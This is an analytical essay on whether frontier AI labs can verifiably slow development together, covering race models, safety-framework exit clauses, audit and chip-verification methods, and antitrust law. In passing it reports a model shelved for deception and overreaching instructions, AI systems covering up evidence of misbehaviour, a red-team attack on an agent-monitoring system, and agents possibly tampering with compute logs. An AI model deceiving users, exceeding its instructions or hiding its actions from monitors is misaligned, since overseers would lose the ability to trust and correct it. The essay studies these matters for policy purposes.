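The economist George Stigler studied a similar problem in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). The members of a cartel agree to keep prices high, but each can gain by secretly offering some customers a discount. Stigler argued that enforcing the agreement consists mostly of detecting this cheating. Once rivals know about a price cut, they can match it, and the cheat gains nothing. Cartels should therefore work best where everyone can see the prices. His ideal case was public contracts, where officials open sealed bids and disclose each firm's offer. Cartels should work worst when they sell to large buyers, since one secret discount can win a lot of business.

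When one member of a cartel cheats, the others can at least notice that they are losing customers. When an AI lab secretly runs extra experiments, its rivals lose no customers until it sells the improved model, perhaps months later. Even then, they would struggle to tell whether the improvement came from cheating or from a good idea. This makes k large in the formula.

All this suggests that labs should know as much as possible about one another. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that some kinds of knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Their model works like this:

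1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
2. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Cutting precautions therefore always improves a team's chance of winning.
3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team scores as 0.
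4. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does. The "enmity" e runs from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team then picks the level of safety that suits it best, given what the others are doing. With µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
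|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A leader that can see a close rival has to cut precautions to stay in front. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity e (up to a maximum of 1), so at full enmity a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. A team that knows nothing about its position can't adjust its risks this way and chooses a more cautious level. However, when enmity and µ are both low, public information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

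The model is crude and describes a single race in which the teams have no agreement. Still, it suggests that while a lab needs to know whether its rivals are keeping to the limit, it may be better off not knowing how close behind they are. Embedded evaluators could report whether a lab is complying without revealing how advanced it is. The capability measure that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to share shows each lab how large its lead is but reveals little about compliance. Armstrong and colleagues point out, however, that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. They would rather reduce enmity, for example through joint projects, or have teams merge.

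### Exit clauses

OpenAI already has a written rule for what it may do if a rival moves first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in areas such as cybersecurity. If another company develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

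- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

This dates from April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. It probably still applies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement. But the text may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way.

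The clause has some merits. It is public, it holds OpenAI to a higher standard than the rival that triggered it, and it gives labs that want OpenAI to stay careful a small extra reason to be careful themselves. But it would be a bad model for a pacing agreement. Any developer can trigger it, including one that never promised anything, so a single careless outsider could release OpenAI from its duties to labs that had kept their word. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. And the condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as other developers behave worse, because OpenAI's own contribution then looks smaller.

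If every lab had a similar clause, safeguards could settle just above those of the least careful lab. This resembles the "ratchet effect" Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team slightly reduces its precautions in response to the others.

Rivals' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

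Anthropic included a comparable provision in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised. The provision allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

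### Money

Roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the AI narrative, according to Axios, and a record one-third of American wealth is tied to the same shares. A real slowdown would therefore hurt many people who have never worked for a lab, and some of them would want it to end. Huamani and Chan also describe Anthropic and OpenAI as racing toward what could be record-breaking public offerings, although OpenAI has postponed its own. A company preparing to sell shares needs to show growth, and once it is public it has to report results every quarter. Both pressures give its leaders reason to care more about the next few months, which lowers δ.

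Following safety rules also uses resources. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra compute. A lab that secretly skipped such monitoring could immediately use that compute for research or customers.

Some commercial pressures encourage labs to keep an agreement. A company preparing to sell shares has a lot to lose if it is caught cheating, and an AI agent that ignores instructions is a poor product. But commercial rivalry also gives labs respectable reasons to break an agreement. In their November statement, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. They were also asking for limits, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes as limits for the labs to agree on. A lab that was falling behind could sincerely believe that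 letting a less careful rival win would be worse than cheating.

### When labs have held back anyway

Labs have sometimes slowed down alone. Anthropic has delayed a training run, and OpenAI held back several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. No lab would do this if the labs were in a pure prisoner's dilemma and thought only about the next few months.

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller runs and product work continued. OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not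 rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

Anthropic did not follow. In the same month it published a 186-page report and said its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

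OpenAI's slowdown was brief. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement, it began releasing the model to businesses as GPT-6 Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model surpassed Anthropic's best model.

OpenAI gave up more in its decision about the next version. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026), but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). People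 had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, 2026).

This is the best evidence so far that a frontier lab will give up something valuable for safety when no rival has promised anything in return. It suggests that the labs' leaders care about more than winning, as they would in the assurance game. But the sacrifice was smaller than it looks. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a strong new model to sell. Customers might not have wanted an agent that deceived them and exceeded its instructions. The wait for a replacement was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

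OpenAI also chose the test, the timing and the remedy for itself. A pacing agreement would sometimes require a lab to hold back a model that its own staff thought was safe, under a rule the lab had come to regret, while a rival seemed to be pulling ahead. That would be much harder than shelving a model that had failed the company's own tests.

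## How could a breach be detected?

A lab that cheats gains more the longer its rivals take to notice, and some breaches are much easier to notice than others. Training a frontier model is among the easier ones because it occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, in buildings that draw as much power as a small city. A better algorithm is harder to notice because it may amount to a few pages of code, and outsiders may see no change at all when a lab uses a new model for the lab's own research.

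Amodei wants to rely mainly on embedded evaluators and calls them the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. They are also the method that had progressed furthest by late 2026.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the terms. Six METR employees have workspace and company equipment at Anthropic, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can make METR remove sensitive information in predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

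METR published its first large assessment with this kind of access three weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran for eleven weeks from 12 August and involved about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of 2.5 full-time evaluators. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included training compute, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

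Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so the public knows roughly where the gaps are.

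Redactions mattered much less in a pilot that METR ran early in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot was about the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, while the autumn assessment was about speed. A lab can show outsiders its safety problems without teaching competitors much, but evidence of how fast it is moving often also reveals how it does so. This is a problem for a pacing agreement because competitors are the ones who need to see that evidence.

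Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is a more basic problem, which is that companies' claims about safety are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators start by producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that outside scientists can judge both the labs and the evaluators. If Cotra is right, safety-case pacing would be very hard to police for now, but a research compute cap would at least give evaluators a number to check.

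### Who pays the evaluators, and what can they stop?

METR is funded by donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs, though it does use a significant amount of free model access from the companies. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so it does not currently need money from labs.

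Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. It wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. An evaluator that is building a business with the company it assesses has more to lose from an unwelcome finding. Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, or standard for what embedded evaluators should see and how they should report it.

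If the evaluators found a serious breach, they could tell Anthropic and perhaps the public, but they couldn't stop Anthropic from continuing to train.

Amodei compared them with the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison fails because a bank supervisor has the authority of the state, whereas Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff.

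The point about authority seems right to me for 2026. The point about closeness is harder to judge. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, and it drew attention to the redactions. On the other hand, Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the assessment team had discussed a role with Anthropic and received a job offer. The evaluator declined the offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, a risk that a bank supervisor doesn't face.

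Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. Such support might fix some of the problems evaluators face. A pacing agreement could also help if it gave evaluators a right of entry that no single lab could withdraw.

Using evaluators also exposes more confidential information than any other method, because they see the most. METR tries to limit the damage by restricting who knows what, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. Still, an evaluator working inside every frontier lab would hold secrets from all of them, which would make it an attractive target. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR key for using public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal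 data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

### Records of computing use

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic broke no promise, since it had no agreement with anyone about the split. But a cap on research compute depends on this number, so an agreement would have to stop the lab from deciding whether it gets checked.

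Such a check would use the lab's own log of the jobs run on its chips. An auditor would see the log, while rivals would see only the totals. Even so, the lab would disclose a lot, because the log shows which experiments it thinks are worth paying for. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive.

Labs need some records of this kind to run their clusters, so this method requires less invention than most. But auditors lack practice at checking such records independently. They have to establish that the log is complete and that the lab labeled its jobs honestly. To check the labels, an auditor could pick jobs at random, read the code and ask the people who ran them what they were for.

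A log can also be wrong without the lab knowing. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat the tools that record what agents do as critical to security. Later that month it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems. That system monitors agents rather than counting chip-hours, but if agents could change a compute log, they could also mislead an auditor who relied on it.

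### Chip sales, power use and satellite images

An auditor cannot use even a good log to find chips that the lab left out of it. Finding those chips requires a count from another source.

Chip makers know how many chips they sold and to whom, and cloud providers know how much computing power each customer rents. They could share this information without revealing a lab's code or methods, so the lab would mostly be disclosing the size and timing of its purchases. However, Google is a frontier lab that also designs AI chips and rents computing power to others, including Anthropic. Google would therefore hold some of the evidence about a competitor, so it would make sense for such records to go only to an auditor.

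The most complete plan for using this evidence comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt led by the United States and China, and their plan is much stricter than pacing. It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments locate existing chips, using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence agencies, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers.
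2. They track new chips from the factory onwards, which is practical because few companies make them.
3. They forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common AI chip) outside monitored facilities.
4. They ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, and approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24.

The third rule can ignore small clusters because they would take so long to do a large training run. An H100 running at half its peak speed does about 10^15 operations per second, so sixteen of them would need roughly two years to reach 10^24 operations, while 100,000 would need under three hours. Members of a pacing agreement would still be training frontier models, so its thresholds would be far higher than 10^24 and it could ignore correspondingly larger clusters.

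*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys chip tracking, inspections and similar methods. It covers specialised AI chips and leaves to later research whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used for violations. It assesses only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, so a method could do well in the survey even if nobody would accept it.

Power use and satellite images can help check whether a chip count is plausible. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, then 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts. Grid operators can see a load of that size, and satellites can photograph the buildings, substations and cooling equipment. These checks use existing tools and reveal few of the lab's secrets. But from outside, a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains models.

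Meters inside the building can give more information about whether its chips are training a model or answering requests. Training makes thousands of chips work in step, so its patterns of power use and network traffic differ from those produced by answering scattered requests. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes measurements of power, heat and networking for this purpose. However, reinforcement learning has models generate huge numbers of answers during training, so the two patterns are probably becoming harder to tell apart.

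### Checks built into chips

Researchers would like the hardware itself to provide proof of what it is running. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes the state of this work from the point of view of people who build the tools. It gives three examples of claims that a lab might one day be able to prove:

- Certain chips are only running finished models, not training new ones.
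- The model that a lab is using for its own AI research is a specific one that has passed certain tests.
- A training run is following agreed code and data.

The second claim matters most for pacing because it concerns the use of a model inside a lab, where there is little other evidence. A waiting period would be much easier to enforce if a lab could prove which model its researchers were using.

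Recomputation is one way to support such claims. A device on the network records a fingerprint of the data that passes between servers, and the lab declares which model and inputs produced that data. A verifier then reruns a random sample of the work on trusted machines and checks that the results match the recorded fingerprints. The sample can be small. If 1% of the work does not match its declaration, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one discrepancy. The lab should only have to show its rivals the verdict. Amodo wants systems that check a narrow set of claims while model weights, customer data and training data stay private.

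In 2026 this was still being piloted. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was building a recomputation system on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. Going from these pilots to a lab's full fleet of chips is an enormous step. Amodo also needs companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools work for only one claim. The labs have not yet agreed on a limit, so the engineers can't know exactly what to build.

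Amodo gives no date for when the verification tools will be ready and expects them to improve step by step. Scher and colleagues would not wait for them. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips from the beginning, and tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would gradually reduce the need for inspections. They think this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. If inspectors could not get enough assurance about some chips, those chips would have to be switched off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. This is simple, but expensive for a company that earns its revenue from those chips.

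The tools may also arrive too late to be reliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report that rates the feasibility of methods for several policy goals, warns that mechanisms able to resist highly capable AI adversaries may be very difficult to build. If so, monitoring would become less reliable as the models it was meant to restrain became more capable.

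Most of this research assumes two hostile governments. Labs in the same country could manage with weaker verification, since they can sign contracts with a common auditor and sue one another. For an agreement among American labs, auditors with good access to compute records might be enough at first, and chip-based checks would be a later improvement.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may know why a lab did something, whereas meters and logs record quantities. A researcher might know that a "safety" project exists mainly to improve capabilities, or that a manager told the team not to mention an experiment to the evaluators. The plans from Amodo and from Scher and colleagues both include whistleblowers as well as technical methods.

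Whistleblowing needs no new technology and is the method most likely to uncover a deliberate lie, but it is unpredictable. Silence is weak evidence that a lab is complying, because employees may fear damaging their careers or losing their shares, and may know only about their own team. How much confidential information the lab loses depends on whom the employee tells. A report to an embedded evaluator need not reveal anything to rivals, while a leak to a newspaper could reveal much more than the breach.

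In July, 1,171 employees signed a letter on pacing, which suggests that a lab planning to cheat could not count on everyone's loyalty. But this protection may weaken as AI models take over more research, because fewer people will need to know about any given project.

### Which evidence suits which limit?

| Limit | Most useful evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Chip counts, power use, compute records | Progress from better data and algorithms |
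| Research compute cap | Audited compute records, with chip counts as a check on the total | Capabilities work under a safety label |
| Waiting period | Internal usage records, evaluators, and eventually chip-based checks | Informal use of a new model in research |
| Safety-case pacing | Evaluators who can test the model and question staff | Dangers for which no good test exists |
| Safety-gated release | Test results and the public release itself | Anything the lab does with the model before release |

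The evidence is best for training runs and releases. Unfortunately, these are also the limits that do least about recursive self-improvement.

The waiting period is perhaps easier to check than it looks. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR learned the dates on which models became available to most Anthropic employees, including models that Anthropic never released. An evaluator checking a waiting period would start with those dates. To check one, METR would still have needed records of what employees then did with the models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

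According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluations difficult to compare. Under an agreement, the same conduct could then count as a breach at one lab and pass at another. The members would need to agree on a method as well as a limit.

### False alarms and missed breaches

Suppose an agreement covers five labs and an auditor reviews each of them once a month, making 60 reviews a year. In three of those reviews, the lab is breaking the limit. The evidence leads the auditor to flag 80% of breaches, but also 10% of the reviews in which the lab kept to the limit.

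On average, the auditor catches 2.4 of the three breaches and raises 5.7 false alarms. Most alarms are therefore false, even though the evidence seems fairly good, because honest months far outnumber dishonest ones.

A second source of evidence helps, but the auditor has to decide how to combine the two. The table assumes that the two sources are equally accurate and that their errors are independent.

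| When the auditor raises an alarm | Breaches caught, out of 3 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one source flags a problem | 2.4 | 5.7 | 30% |
| Either of two sources does | 2.9 | 10.8 | 21% |
| Both sources do | 1.9 | 0.6 | 77% |

False alarms could do serious harm. A lab that hears its rival has cheated may start racing, and it will be hard to persuade it to stop if the report turns out to be wrong. Auditors should therefore investigate a flag from either source privately, and tell the other labs only when a second source supports it.

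The stricter rule misses more than a third of breaches in any one month, but the auditor gets more chances to catch a lab that keeps cheating. After three monthly reviews, there is only about a 5% chance that the two sources have never flagged the same month. That figure assumes that the auditor's mistakes in different months are unrelated. If the auditor missed the breach because nobody mentioned a particular team, the next two reviews will probably miss it too.

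Anthropic's experience suggests that a breach can be hard to recognize, although the example assumes that everyone would recognize one. Brinsa recounts that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

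METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. If a pacing agreement had required Anthropic to stop at that threshold, its rivals would have waited that long to learn only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed it.

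## Does antitrust law allow rivals to slow down together?

A lab might not be able to sue a rival for breaking a pacing agreement, because the agreement itself could be illegal. US antitrust law exists to keep companies competing, and judges are especially suspicious when direct competitors agree to offer customers less.

No court has ruled on an agreement to slow down AI. Judging from older cases, labs can probably share safety findings and adopt a common test with little legal risk. If they agree among themselves to delay their models, they run a serious risk of breaking the law, even if their reasons are sincere.

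### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main statute is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover almost any business contract, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable:

- Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain kinds of agreement without listening to any justification. Price fixing is the standard example. The plaintiff mostly just has to prove that competitors made the agreement.
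- Under the rule of reason, the court looks at the effects. The plaintiff has to show substantial harm to competition. The defendant can then point to a benefit for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same thing.

Both rules apply only to agreements, so a lab that slows down alone does not violate section 1, even if it hopes others will follow. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period therefore does not violate section 1.

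Anyone who wins a private antitrust suit can recover three times their loss. The Justice Department can also prosecute violations as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years, though it usually does so only for price fixing and similar schemes. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials decide not to. A lab's lawyers might therefore advise against an agreement even if they thought it would survive in court.

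### Sharing findings, adopting a test, delaying a model

If a lab discovered that its model could switch off monitoring software and told its rivals how to check for the same fault, a court would almost certainly judge the exchange under the rule of reason. The benefit is obvious, and the labs would still compete on everything else.

In 2000, the Justice Department reviewed a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange information about cyberattacks. The department did not object, partly because the companies would not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. Labs could warn one another about dangers on similar terms. But a lab that tells its rivals "we are holding our next model until March" is discussing future products, and sharing a capability measure, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do, comes close to that. An auditor who told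 the other labs only whether each one had complied would reduce the legal risk and protect secrets.

Labs may be cautious about working together even where the law is fairly permissive. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests the labs may have feared that including unreleased models would bring more scrutiny from regulators.

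Adopting a common test is also fairly safe legally. Industries routinely write safety standards, and courts usually judge them under the rule of reason. The legal risk is greater when companies use a standard to shut out a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a private standards body's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying exempt from antitrust law. A test that only the richest labs could afford to run would invite a similar complaint.

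The antitrust risk depends heavily on what the labs promise to do with the results. If each lab publishes its score and then decides for itself what to do, the labs have not agreed to any restraint. If they all promise not to sell a model that fails, they have agreed to safety-gated release, which limits what customers can buy. Such an agreement is probably easier to defend than a fixed delay, because a lab can release its model as soon as it passes.

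An outright agreement to delay is the most dangerous case. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court put agreements to limit output alongside price fixing as conduct that courts ordinarily condemn per se. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could fall into this category, depending on its design. Applying the law to Alaga and Schuett's proposal, in which one lab's failed test leads others to pause, he finds three levels of risk:

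- **Each lab decides for itself under public pressure.** The risk is low, since there is no agreement.
- **Each lab signs a separate contract with a common auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses.** This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one lab's failure still keeps another lab's product off the market.
- **The labs sign a formal agreement with one another.** This has the highest risk of per se treatment.

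Felstead notes that the features that would make a pause work (commitments, a duty to notify the other labs, verification and consequences for cheating) would also prove an illegal agreement. Documenting and policing the agreement better therefore leaves a plaintiff with less to prove.

A research compute cap is harder to classify. In Dean and Larsen's example, a capped lab serves far more customers than before, so its output in the ordinary sense rises and only its rate of improvement falls. Judges also tend to keep the per se rule for kinds of restraint they know from long experience, and none has seen a compute cap. The labs would have a good argument for the rule of reason, but they would still have to win under that rule.

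Even one of OpenAI's oldest safety promises could raise antitrust problems. Its charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to accept the help. Keeping the promise could therefore create an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

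### Is safety a defence?

The closest Supreme Court decision is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prevented engineers from competing on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers towards poor work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so a court could not consider whether competition was bad for a particular industry.

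The labs' case for pacing is that competition drives each of them to move faster than is safe. This is awkward for them because the engineers lost with very nearly the same argument.

Unlike the engineers' ban, which covered every project, simple or complicated, a pause after a failed test would target a specific danger. Felstead also thinks a court might be more charitable to AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. Or the labs could argue that a pause benefits customers, since an agent that deceives its user is a worse product. But if customers want safer agents, labs can compete to supply them, and it is hard to see why they would need to agree on a delay.

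In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about college athletes, the Court repeated that organisations wanting special treatment for their social aims should ask Congress. A lab would therefore be unwise to rely on judges to make an exception for its agreement.

### What happened to the carmakers

Carmakers have twice faced antitrust action over agreements about the pace of technology. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main US carmakers and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had been sharing patents and research since the 1950s, and presented this as cooperation for cleaner air, but the government alleged that they had agreed not to compete and had installed devices later than they could have.

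The case ended that October in a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The companies admitted nothing but promised not to work together to hold back pollution controls.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million. They and Daimler had agreed on tank sizes for AdBlue, a liquid that cleans diesel exhaust, and had shared sensitive information about it. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development, rather than on prices or market shares, as a cartel.

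The Commission also told the companies they were free to standardise the opening through which drivers fill the tank, discuss quality standards for the liquid, and develop dosing software together. The difference between this permitted cooperation and what the Commission prohibited is much like the difference between a shared AI safety test and a shared limit on progress.

The car cases are an imperfect comparison because the carmakers held back technology that would have protected the public, while AI labs would be slowing down to try to protect it. But in both cases the authorities treated slower improvement as a harm in itself. Neither case would settle the question in an American court, since a consent decree sets no precedent and the Commission applies European law. But frontier labs also sell their models in Europe, and a waiver from the US government would not bind the Commission.

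### Why a court would not enforce the agreement

If an agreement violates section 1, courts will not order anyone to keep it or award damages against a company that breaks it.

The Supreme Court explained the limits of this rule in *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959). A buyer who had not paid for onions argued that the sale was part of an illegal plan to keep onions off the market and prop up the price. The Court made him pay because an order to pay for goods did not itself restrain trade, but it would not have enforced the illegal plan itself.

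An auditor of a pacing agreement might therefore still be able to collect its fee. But a lab could not get a court to make its rival observe an illegal waiting period or pay a fine that the agreement imposed for cheating. The rival could argue in its defence that the agreement was illegal. Suing would also make the agreement's terms public, so customers' lawyers could read them.

The labs could send disputes to a private arbitrator instead, but this works only if the losing side pays willingly. If it refuses, the winner has to ask a court to enforce the decision. American labs can therefore rely on suing one another only if their agreement is lawful. If it isn't, they lose one of their advantages over rival governments.

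### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. The four live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They make a single claim under section 1 and ask for triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

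The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their description of an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They also cite the July statement on pacing and a working group that they say company representatives had attended regularly since July. In addition, they cite OpenAI policy chief Chris Lehane's confirmation on 15 September that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

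The plaintiffs emphasize an exchange between Amodei and Altman about antitrust law. Amodei had written that the government should mediate safety discussions among the labs "or at least enable" them, which would require it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could start giving people more confidence in AI safety before it had an exemption or a new law, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request proves the labs knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's reply proves they went ahead anyway.

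That seems unfair to both men. A careful company should ask whether something is lawful, and plenty of joint safety work needs no exemption. Altman can be right about sharing findings and common tests, and Amodei can also be right that labs need legal protection before they discuss limits on pace.

The plaintiffs also need to show that they lost something. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains their theory of a "quality-adjusted overcharge": subscribers pay partly for a stream of better models, so if the labs agree to improve their models more slowly, subscribers pay the same price for less. The plaintiffs concede that the effect has not yet reached any product, because development takes months, but argue that the agreement has already changed the labs' incentives.

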